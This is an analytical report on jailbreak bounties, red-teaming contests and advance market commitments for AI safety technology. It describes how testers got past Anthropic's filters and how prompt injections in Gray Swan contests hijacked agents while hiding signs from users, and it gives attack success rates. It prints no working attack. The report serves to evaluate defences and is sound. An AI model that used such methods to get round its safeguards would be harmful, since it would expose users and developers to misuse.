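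In 2023 Rethink Priorities thought a trial of bounties was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but was unsure whether they would still do more good than harm as models became more capable. It advised organisers to review the dangers every year and to stop if the risk grew too great. Models are now far more capable, so its 2023 judgement isn't good evidence that a public bounty for dangerous biological knowledge would be safe today.

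Companies' programmes have only some of these benefits. OpenAI's biology bounty limits accidents by giving vetted people a fixed set of questions. But a programme that rewards only the first success, or only new methods, gives people no reason to report an attack that others have already reported. The company then doesn't learn how many people can find the attack, which was one of the main things Rethink Priorities hoped bounties would reveal.

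### Outside judges and capability thresholds

Rethink Priorities preferred a design in which an independent organisation or a government, rather than the developer, would define a dangerous capability and pay anyone who showed that a publicly available model had it. For example, the threshold might be that a model can copy itself to a new server and keep running without human help. A researcher who got a model to do this would collect the reward even if its developer insisted that the behaviour was harmless. The proposal allowed for rewards of up to $1 million, and organisers would publish every submission they considered safe to release.

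Companies mostly built something closer to the third option in Rethink Priorities' report, in which trusted researchers test a private system by invitation. Anthropic's programmes in August 2024 and May 2025 fit this well, because they gave researchers access to safeguards before release, when a discovery can still affect the product. But the report imagined giving testers special tools, such as the ability to see a model's internal activity or train it further, and rewards of up to $100,000. Current programmes offer less money and, as far as their published terms show, less access.

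A contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, may be the closest match to the 2023 proposal's first choice. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. As in the 2023 proposal, the same testers examine models from several developers. However, getting past a safeguard does not by itself demonstrate a dangerous capability. A model's answer to a forbidden question might be too poor to help anyone, and a model with a dangerous ability might show it without any jailbreak.

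A threshold bounty would give a government better evidence for deciding whether to restrict a model, but it would be more dangerous to run because entrants win by making the model do what people fear. A sponsor could reduce the danger by accepting a safe substitute, such as copying a model between two isolated computers, but would then have to convince people that the substitute is realistic. For biology, a list of questions and a confidential panel of experts may be the most that anyone should attempt. An independent body could still run that panel, which would deal with the developer's conflict of interest without inviting the public to produce dangerous material.

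### Are the restrictions justified?

The 2026 forum post argues that the companies' programmes are too narrow and too small. It proposes that they reward reports of almost any fault that could do substantial harm, unless the user was simply careless. It also criticises the programmes' reproducibility rules, NDAs and small number of payments, though some of its complaints are stronger than others.

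The companies say that a bounty should pay for something they can fix. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". To qualify for its safety bounty, a report must describe a problem that a clear set of steps can address. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security flaws, which need repair, from features that people can abuse. Such a feature may be useful to everyone else, so Google may want to protect it against large-scale abuse without removing it.

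This reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for biological jailbreaks, which have no simple fix either. The company evidently values the information and can judge success without asking the researcher for a fix. Requiring one also excludes the people most likely to find deep faults, because outsiders who can see only a model's answers usually can't explain how to retrain it.

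Volume is a better argument for a narrow scope, since people can produce near-identical jailbreaks in bulk. Many would yield only rude language or facts that anyone can find with a search engine, and OpenAI explicitly excludes both. But the company could pay for reports of more serious harm without receiving too many to handle. It could add set questions on cyberattacks or chemical weapons to its private programme, as Anthropic did for both subjects in 2024.

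On OpenAI's page, the requirement that an attack work at least half the time applies to prompt injection and the theft of data from agents. The forum post's complaint about reproducibility is partly a misreading, because it treats this requirement as a general rule. Under the actual general rule, which the post also quotes, OpenAI may accept an unreliable attack if its effects are serious and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke.

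For prompt injection, though, the 50 percent threshold seems too high. If 10,000 agents read a malicious web page that hijacks only 5 percent of them, the attacker controls about 500. OpenAI presumably set the threshold to limit the work of checking reports. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an attack work at least once, staff would need to try it five times if it works half the time and 59 times if it works 5 percent of the time. But a computer can run those trials, and the company could ask the researcher to submit a log of the first hundred trials. It could also pay less for unreliable attacks instead of excluding them.

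The complaint about NDAs is stronger. OpenAI's April 2026 terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under NDA. A company has a strong reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, since publishing it would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon. It has much less reason to stop a researcher from saying that she succeeded, how long it took, or whether the company fixed the problem. Those facts would let outsiders judge the safeguards without helping an attacker much. An NDA could also let her publish a general description of the jailbreak after a fixed time, with an independent biologist to settle disputes about what is too dangerous to publish.

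The small number of payments is harder to interpret. When the forum post appeared, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. By comparison, the company's security bounty has rewarded an average of about a dozen flaws a month. The forum post dates the safety bounty to July 2025, but OpenAI didn't launch it publicly until March 2026, so it may have had very few participants for most of that time.

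The low number could mean that OpenAI's agents are hard to attack, which the forum post describes as the most likely explanation. It could also mean that few people looked, or that OpenAI rejected good reports. Telling these explanations apart requires the number of submissions and the reasons for rejection, as well as the number of rewarded reports. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing that information and letting an independent reviewer read a random sample of rejected reports. The forum post proposes something similar, along with internal studies of whether these programmes help at all.

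Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept its programme invitation-only so that it could give researchers timely feedback. Vetting also keeps dangerous material away from strangers, but applicants have to show relevant experience, which is hard for talented newcomers. The forum post suggests letting newcomers prove themselves on a test system that contains nothing sensitive. This would take few resources to try, and it would restore some of the chance to find new talent that Rethink Priorities wanted from bounties.

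### Legal protection

A researcher who attacks an AI system without permission may break the company's terms of service or computer misuse laws. A safe harbour is a promise that the company will not take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. Without one, a cautious researcher may decide that even a generous reward isn't worth the risk.

In the security bounty policy it published in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against researchers over their research if it decides that they acted in good faith. Researchers must test only to find and report flaws, and must do no more than necessary to prove that a flaw exists. They may not attack other people's accounts, keep any data they obtain, or demand payment as a condition of reporting.

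Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company. The lack of protection from other companies matters for a team like Hacktron, whose route into OpenAI involved a third company's software. The promise also covers legal action but not account suspension, so Anthropic could still suspend a researcher whose prompts looked like an attempt to build a weapon.

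It is also unclear how far the policy protects people who study jailbreaks. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. Inviting reports protects researchers less than explicitly permitting the testing behind them. A developer that wants help with model behaviour could easily give that permission, even if it doesn't want to pay for every report.

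Anthropic's publication policy is less restrictive than the biology programmes' NDAs. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws and asks them to coordinate the timing. But they must not reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for this confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. A fixed deadline would give the company time to fix flaws and reassure researchers that it could not delay publication forever.

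### Flaws that affect several companies

Anthropic's security policy also leaves researchers free to report similar flaws to other organisations. This is valuable because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. An NDA that covers all findings could prevent such reports. For example, a researcher who defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards and realises that the same prompt might work on Claude could need OpenAI's permission to warn Anthropic.

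Even researchers who are free to share a flaw find it difficult to do so. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use.

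Developers also complain that vague reports are hard to investigate. A report that somebody jailbroke "Claude", for example, leaves out which of Anthropic's models and versions was involved, and whether the person used Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the details to an open text box.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form, to address these problems. The researcher answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. It produces a standard, machine-readable report. She can download the report and send it herself, or have it sent to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases of her choice at once.

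The form also gives guidance on sexual images of children, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. Possessing such an image is a crime in many places, whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves one as evidence that a model can produce it may break the law, even if the developer has granted her a safe harbour.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked some security researchers to file reports about real flaws they had already found. This is good evidence that the form is usable and that developers have taken an interest in it. It doesn't show that developers repair flaws any faster, which would require comparing repair times for FLARE-AI reports with those for similar reports sent in the usual way.

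Bounties could also discourage people from using a shared form such as FLARE-AI, which distributes reports but does not pay for them. Most bounties reward only the first person to report a flaw to the company offering the bounty. A researcher who sends the same jailbreak to five developers may earn money from only one of them, and if she has signed an NDA, she might forfeit that reward by telling the other four. Companies could remove this conflict by accepting FLARE-AI reports as bounty submissions and exempting warnings to other affected developers from their NDAs. They could also share the cost of a reward for a flaw that affects them all, so that a researcher would earn more by warning every company than by reporting only to the one that pays most.

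## Have jailbreak bounties and red-teaming contests changed AI models?

Paid attacks have helped change at least one important safeguard. Anthropic redesigned the filters around its Claude models after testers, many of them working for bounties, got past earlier versions. Other developers test new models with attacks that people submitted to public contests. It is much harder to show that the rewards caused these changes, because the companies were already testing and rebuilding their safeguards.

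### Anthropic's private bounty

The most complete records are for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Each filter is a language model trained to recognise harmful text. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and uses a model to generate the filters' training examples from it. The output filter checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

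Anthropic had already built a prototype defense against jailbreaks when it announced its private bounty in August 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied to attack the prototype and Anthropic invited 405. Only about 183 counted as active, which required at least 15 queries and three blocked attempts. The full $15,000 reward required a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but partial success earned a smaller amount.

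Nobody got all ten answers. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine of the 113 reports had more than six such answers. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report had more than five that counted.

Anthropic paid testers $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long they had worked. Its best estimate is that they worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they earned about $20 an hour on average. The estimate of hours relies on the testers' own reports and may be too high.

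The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, a rate Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractical. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks, so the unclaimed top reward was weak evidence that a usable filter could do the same.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, but the bounty did pay for partial success, and the paper reports it.

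Testers also made two useful discoveries that a test of the filters alone would have missed. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had installed the system, which let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. Many of the highest-scoring reports earned their scores by exploiting the grading method, not by defeating the filters.

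### The public trial

By early 2025 Anthropic had a more practical version of the filters, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than Claude did without them and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. From 3 to 10 February the company let anyone try to get a demonstration to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results.

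About 13,960 people tried the demonstration, but only 339 got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that was borderline universal. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000, because it also rewarded two people who had passed every level without qualifying for a prize.

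Anthropic announced the prizes on 5 February, two days after the trial opened, so anyone who started before then did not do so for the money. The post gives only totals. Daily counts of serious participants would give a rough idea of how much effort the prizes added, although news coverage was also drawing people in.

The two tests are hard to compare because the public version refused far fewer harmless requests, covered only chemical weapons, and had an automatic grader that told people at once whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. But the public test showed that a filter practical enough for everyday use could be broken within a week, which the private bounty had not shown.

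### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic did not change the filters during the trial, so that everyone attacked the same system, and said it would use the findings in later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing showed attackers could exploit the early system because it judged questions and answers separately. Anthropic replaced it with a filter that reads each answer alongside the question.

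The combined filter needed 50 percent more compute. Anthropic therefore added a first filter that needs little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to a more demanding one. In the production version, the first filter reads the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute. This version flagged 0.05 percent of queries when Anthropic tried it on real traffic in December 2025.

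Bounty participants attacked all four versions, for top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, an attack is a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Version | Testers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
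| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the production version were exactly as easy to break as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions, showing testers the old questions with their marking schemes, and moving money from partial successes to universal ones. Some of these changes should have made testers more effective, which would make the low final rate more impressive, but their combined effect is unknown.

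There is better evidence that testers' work influenced the design. Anthropic compared possible filters on about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks, all from testers whose exchanges had not been used to train the filters. This implies that other testers' exchanges had been used. The combined filter is a design change, which is a step further along the chain from reward to less harm than blocking the particular attacks people reported.

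### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan runs public contests that cover many developers' models, whereas Anthropic's bounties covered only its own filters. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held a contest on AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's design. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule for the agent to follow. In one, a medical assistant must not show a patient anyone else's records, and an entrant succeeds by getting it to do so. Entrants did not know which of 22 models they were attacking. An automated judge decided whether each attack succeeded, and human experts heard appeals. Prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and the first success against a target.

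Late in the year, Gray Swan held a successor that covered only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply to the user that anything was wrong.

| | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
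| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The prize money came to about $86 per participant in both contests, or $2.77 per successful attack in the first and $4.63 in the second. Any bounty pays far more than that for a valid report. Leaderboards and the pleasure of winning must have supplied much of the motivation, as medals did for Victorian plough makers.

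Every model in the spring contest failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent. In the later contest, the success rate of attempts ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

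The two contests do not show that agents improved, because the later one used new scenarios and made success harder to achieve. The spring percentages are also shares of sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Overall, about 3 percent of attempts succeeded in each contest. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates do not measure security in real use. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which made the task easier than it would be for most criminals.

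The differences between models are more trustworthy, because most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to how often attacks on a model succeeded. Developers clearly differ in how well they protect their agents, and the sponsors can see how they compare. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre took part in the study, calls such contests "a unique way" to assess security under pressure from attackers.

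Gray Swan now runs the contest regularly, with several rounds in 2026. The largest yet, the $300,000 contest, began in October. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, sponsored the prizes. Kahn reports that new scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that in 2024 clever testers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and that developers have since made their models much more robust. Fredrikson sells testing to those developers, but the contest results fit his account.

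### How developers use the attacks

A contest can keep influencing models after it ends if developers reuse the attacks. Gray Swan and its partners used the spring entries to build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a private set of 4,700 successful attacks. When they ran it on 19 models, one attack per scenario made the models break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, and ten attacks raised the rate to nearly 100 percent for most models. Two of the 19 models had not been in the contest, so the attacks were not limited to their original targets.

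Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success more than 99 percent of the time. The real figure is lower presumably because Opus 4.5 resists some kinds of attack almost completely and remains open to others. These figures would be much more useful than a single average to a customer deciding what to let an agent do.

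Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, includes tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained partly on techniques from its contests. The attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. It broke fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. In the other areas, including cyberattacks and prompt injection, few attempts worked, but the attacker eventually broke most scenarios.

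Both companies released their models anyway. That may have been reasonable, since no developer has a model that resists every attack and Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals. But the system cards are then evidence that the models were tested, and only weak evidence that a contest changed a release decision. Releasing a model with known weaknesses is more serious for Beam because its weights are open and anyone can download them. Reflection says it will focus on the weak areas next, but it can't fix the copies people already have.

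OpenAI faced the same limit when it ran a $500,000 challenge on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, through the competition site Kaggle in 2025. The contest drew more than 600 submissions, and 15 teams presented their work at a closing symposium, according to Durner, one of the prizewinners. OpenAI could apply fixes only to later models. The findings might still have been valuable for those models, since at least one also applied to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Nothing public connects a particular submission to a change in a later model, though OpenAI could have published a short list of what it did about the winning entries.

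### Bias bounties and the Twitter contest

Some organisations have also paid people to find bias, meaning systematic errors that treat some groups unfairly. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports a search that found five such programmes, all American.

| Organiser | Started | What entrants worked on | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Harms from its image-cropping tool | $7,000 |
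| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | A model to label faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Biased answers from an open-source language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Language models belonging to its customers | Depends on the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Three contests, on model outputs, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each |

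Several of these contests could hardly have changed a product. The Bias Buccaneers asked people to build something new, and much of Humane Intelligence's work used datasets rather than commercial models. The winner of the Defense Department's contest found discrimination against pregnant women in the model's answers, but the survey records no resulting change. Kucenko and colleagues found only one company, Twitter, that held a public contest about its own AI tool.

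Twitter used a tool that chose which part of a picture to show in a preview, and people suspected it of racial bias. The company held a contest to find the tool's harms and also stopped using the tool for some purposes, so the case looks like a success at first.

However, Twitter announced the contest only after it had partly withdrawn the tool, so the prizes contributed nothing to the withdrawal. Users had complained in 2020, and the company had then analysed the tool and published its findings before partly withdrawing it. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, pointed out that the people who first raised the problem got no reward.

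The contest may still have added knowledge. Twitter required entrants to go well beyond its published analysis, and the organisers said the entries revealed biases other than race and gender. But Twitter had already partly retired the tool, so little was left to fix. A contest about the system that ranked posts in users' timelines could have led to much larger changes, though Twitter kept that system closed.

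The scoring may also have influenced which harms entrants looked for. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, which gave entrants a reason to neglect small groups such as transgender users. This weighting causes little trouble in security bounties, but in a bias contest it works against some of the people the contest was supposed to help.

### The reward, the company's own tests or existing plans?

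The dates settle the Twitter case. They are less decisive for Constitutional Classifiers, where at least three things could explain why the filters improved.

Anthropic's existing plans explain much of the change. The company had built the first filters before the bounty opened, and its safety policy required strong safeguards before releasing models that could help people make CBRN weapons. It therefore needed working filters to sell its most capable models. It also had commercial reasons to make the filters cheaper and to stop them refusing harmless questions, and the later versions improved most clearly on cost.

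The company's own testing explains some of the rest. Before the public trial, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against the updated filters, and 4.4 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent without filters. Reflection also reduced successful attacks on Beam through its own testing, without a contest. Its engineers measured how often a standard prompt injection worked, then added a short policy to the software that runs the model. The success rate fell from 3.1 to 0.3 percent in one test and from 3.6 percent to zero in another. The tests used a fixed attack, however, and an attacker who adapted to the policy might do better.

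Companies can also hire outside testers without offering a prize. Reflection had two contractors spend 1,500 hours attacking Beam and trained the model on failures from earlier rounds. The same report is much vaguer about how the contest-based tests affected training.

The bounty most plausibly influenced the redesign that produced the combined filter. Paid outsiders found serious weaknesses in the separate filters, and the redesign addressed weaknesses of that kind. But Anthropic's staff, two government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI were also attacking various versions, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say who found what first. The bounty probably exposed some weaknesses sooner, but it is unlikely to be the reason Anthropic built the filters or kept improving them.

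A model can also improve after a contest without the contest having caused the improvement. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from one contest, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, within weeks of that contest, so it almost certainly did not train the model on those attacks. It may have learned something from an earlier contest that it sponsored in the spring. Without the release date, the drop from 45 to 16 percent would look like good evidence that the later contest had made the model safer.

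A developer could measure what bounty data added to a filter by training one version on all its data and another on everything except the attacks from the bounty, then having new testers attack both without knowing which is which. This test would not capture ideas that engineers had picked up from reading the reports, or account for attacks that the company would have found by itself a month later. To help identify those attacks, the company could keep a dated log of who found each weakness first. Both the test and the log would cost little compared with the bounty.

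### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A reward could go unclaimed because nobody capable tried very hard, but the company offering it will be inclined to treat an unclaimed reward as proof of safety.

Suppose a company thinks its filter is as likely to be weak as strong. A skilled tester who makes a serious attempt has a 90 percent chance of breaking a weak filter and a 10 percent chance of breaking a strong one. If the company learns that such a tester tried and failed, the probability that the filter is weak falls from 50 to 10 percent.

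If there is only a one in five chance that anyone with the necessary skill made a serious attempt, the reward would go unclaimed 82 percent of the time with a weak filter and 98 percent with a strong one. An unclaimed reward would then lower the probability that the filter is weak only from 50 to 46 percent, so the company would learn almost nothing.

Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's two-stage filter, and nobody found a method that got every question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. If the company had relied on the bounty alone, it would have wrongly concluded that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

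The best attackers may stay away for several reasons. An expert who spends 200 hours pursuing a $35,000 reward, with a one in five chance of winning it, would earn an average of $35 an hour, and a consultancy would surely pay more. Some experts will not sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a criminal with a working method would not want to reveal it. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models as the work has become more technical. If so, rewards will go unclaimed more often even if the models stop improving.

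The number of participants is a poor measure of effort. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its first bounty were active, and only about one in forty visitors to the public trial got past a single question. Hours worked are a better measure, but even a large total is limited evidence of security. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries come at random, we can be 95 percent confident only that they take at least about 580 hours on average. Four people working full time could put in 580 hours in under a month, which a government or well-funded group could easily afford.

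The same calculation applies to counts of attempts. Willison (2026) discussed a case where 6,000 prompt injection attempts had all failed. Willison thought that developers' training against these attacks seemed to be working, but would not rely on it where a success could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. At the 95 percent level, 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as one in 2,000, and an attacker who can automate the work could make 2,000 attempts in an afternoon. This limit applies only to attempts of similar quality to those already made.

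An unclaimed reward is more informative if the sponsor knows how skilled its testers are. To find out, the sponsor could give them two unlabeled systems, the real one and a copy with a weakness that its own experts needed about 100 hours to find. If the testers break only the copy, that is evidence that the real system's safeguards work. If they break neither, they may lack the skill to find such weaknesses, and the sponsor learns very little about its safeguards. Gray Swan's contests already provide a rough version of this check, because the people who rarely succeeded against Opus 4.5 often succeeded against other models. The sponsor could also pay a few proven experts by the hour, so that it knows somebody capable has tried.

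## Could a promise to buy make safety technology worth developing?

Bounties and contests pay people to find weaknesses in existing products. Other safety technology is not yet on sale, and firms have little reason to develop it while they doubt anyone will pay. A sponsor can remove that doubt with an advance market commitment, which sets the terms of sale before the work begins. Donors used one to get a pneumococcal vaccine to poorer countries, and it probably helped. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have signed one for AI safety technology. One important difference from the vaccine is that the companies that would have to install the devices proposed so far may not want them.

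### How a commitment makes an investment worthwhile

Suppose a firm must spend $40 million to design a safety device for data centres and set up a production line, after which each device costs $1,000 to make. A government agency wants 20,000 of them and would pay up to $5,000 each. At $5,000, the firm would earn $80 million above the cost of making the devices, twice what it had invested.

But the firm has to invest the $40 million before it bargains, and it can't get that money back. If the agency then offers $1,500 per device, the firm does better to accept, because it still makes $500 on each. It earns $10 million from the sales but loses $30 million on the whole project. Managers who expect this won't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) explain the commitment as a solution to it in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*.

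The agency has its own worries. It doesn't know what the devices cost to make, so a sole supplier could charge far too much, and a loosely worded promise might oblige it to buy devices that don't work. A commitment addresses both sides' fears:

1. The sponsor publishes a product standard and names an independent body to test against it.
2. The sponsor puts a fixed sum into a fund, under a binding contract.
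3. Firms develop the product with their own money.
4. When a product passes, buyers pay no more than a price ceiling, and the fund adds a subsidy for each unit sold.
5. When the fund runs out, the subsidy stops, but the firm must keep selling at or below the ceiling for an agreed period.

Suppose the ceiling is $1,500 and the subsidy covers all 20,000 devices. Sales at the ceiling price bring in $10 million above production costs, so the fund has to supply the other $30 million. If the device might fail after the firm has spent its $40 million, the fund must be larger:

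| Chance that development succeeds | Smallest fund that makes investing worthwhile | Subsidy per device | Sponsor's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 million | $1,500 | $30 million |
| 80% | $40 million | $2,000 | $32 million |
| 50% | $70 million | $3,500 | $35 million |
| 20% | $190 million | $9,500 | $38 million |

The sponsor has to promise much more for a risky project, but its average payout rises slowly because it pays nothing if the project fails. In the last row, the devices would have to be worth $11,000 each to society to justify the attempt.

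The firm must also believe the promise. If its managers think there is a one in five chance that the sponsor will back out, the fund in the third row has to grow from $70 million to $87.5 million. A trusted third party can reassure them by holding the money, as the World Bank did for the vaccine.

Under a plain subsidy per unit, a sole supplier might collect the whole fund over ten years with a small factory or over two with a large one. The large factory brings in the money sooner but no more of it, so the firm may build the small one and leave most buyers waiting. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, therefore recommend tying each firm's share of the fund to the capacity it promises. Tying the two together matters most for a product that is nearly ready, where the main problem is making enough of it. For a distant product, the sponsor mainly has to make research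 worthwhile, and it helps if buyers pay part of the price, because that shows whether anyone wants a product that meets the standard.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

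Firms competed for ten-year supply contracts with a ceiling of $3.50 a dose. Gavi projected a need for 200 million doses a year, and each firm's share of the fund equalled the share of those doses it promised to supply. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. If Gavi bought all those doses at the ceiling price for ten years, each firm would also receive $1.05 billion in ordinary payments, more than it would get from the subsidy.

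Gavi's price stayed low. It was paying $2.90 a dose by 2020, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more and the US government paid $137. Sixty of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine by 2016. By 2018 it had reached nearly half of the target children in Gavi countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world.

Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the pneumococcal vaccine saved 700,000 lives. They do not credit all of those lives to the commitment, because nobody knows when the vaccine would have arrived without it or at what price. Instead, they compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents severe diarrhoea and which Gavi helped countries buy over a similar period without a commitment. For each vaccine, they divide coverage in the poorer countries Gavi supports by coverage worldwide. Coverage in those countries caught up almost five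 years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

The comparison is useful but weak, because with only one vaccine on each side, any other difference between them could explain the gap. The measure also looks better when countries outside Gavi are slow to adopt a vaccine. All three economists helped design the scheme, and *Unjournal Evals*, an outside assessment of their paper, calls for further checks on the estimates. Pinsent (2024), in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, goes further than the evidence by summarising the result as a five-year acceleration of both development and distribution, since the rotavirus comparison covers only distribution.

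### Criticisms of the vaccine scheme

Much of the criticism comes from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), in a 2020 report discussed by Kudymowa and colleagues. MSF points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and that other firms were already developing theirs when the scheme began. The problem was price, so the commitment did little to speed up research. Snyder replied that the scheme was meant to increase production of a vaccine that was nearly ready. That is a fair defence, but it makes the scheme a poor precedent for technology that nobody has invented yet. Kudymowa and colleagues note that nobody had tested a commitment on such technology by 2022.

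Gavi was also short of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF says an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it as a result. Pfizer and GSK had expanded production only enough to meet their contracts, which relied on forecasts that proved too low. Shortages were worse for rotavirus vaccine, which the commitment did not cover, so the commitment may still have helped. But a sponsor evidently cannot expect firms to build more capacity than the contract specifies.

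Competition was limited too. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the money and had no rival until the Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019, with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2. Kremer and colleagues reply that holding back some of the fund may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter, though it also received substantial push funding. But the more money a sponsor reserves for later entrants, the smaller the reward for being first.

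Critics also argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that paying too little does more harm than paying too much. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 does more good than a price of $2 if there is even a 4 percent chance that firms would stay away at the lower price. But they concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less.

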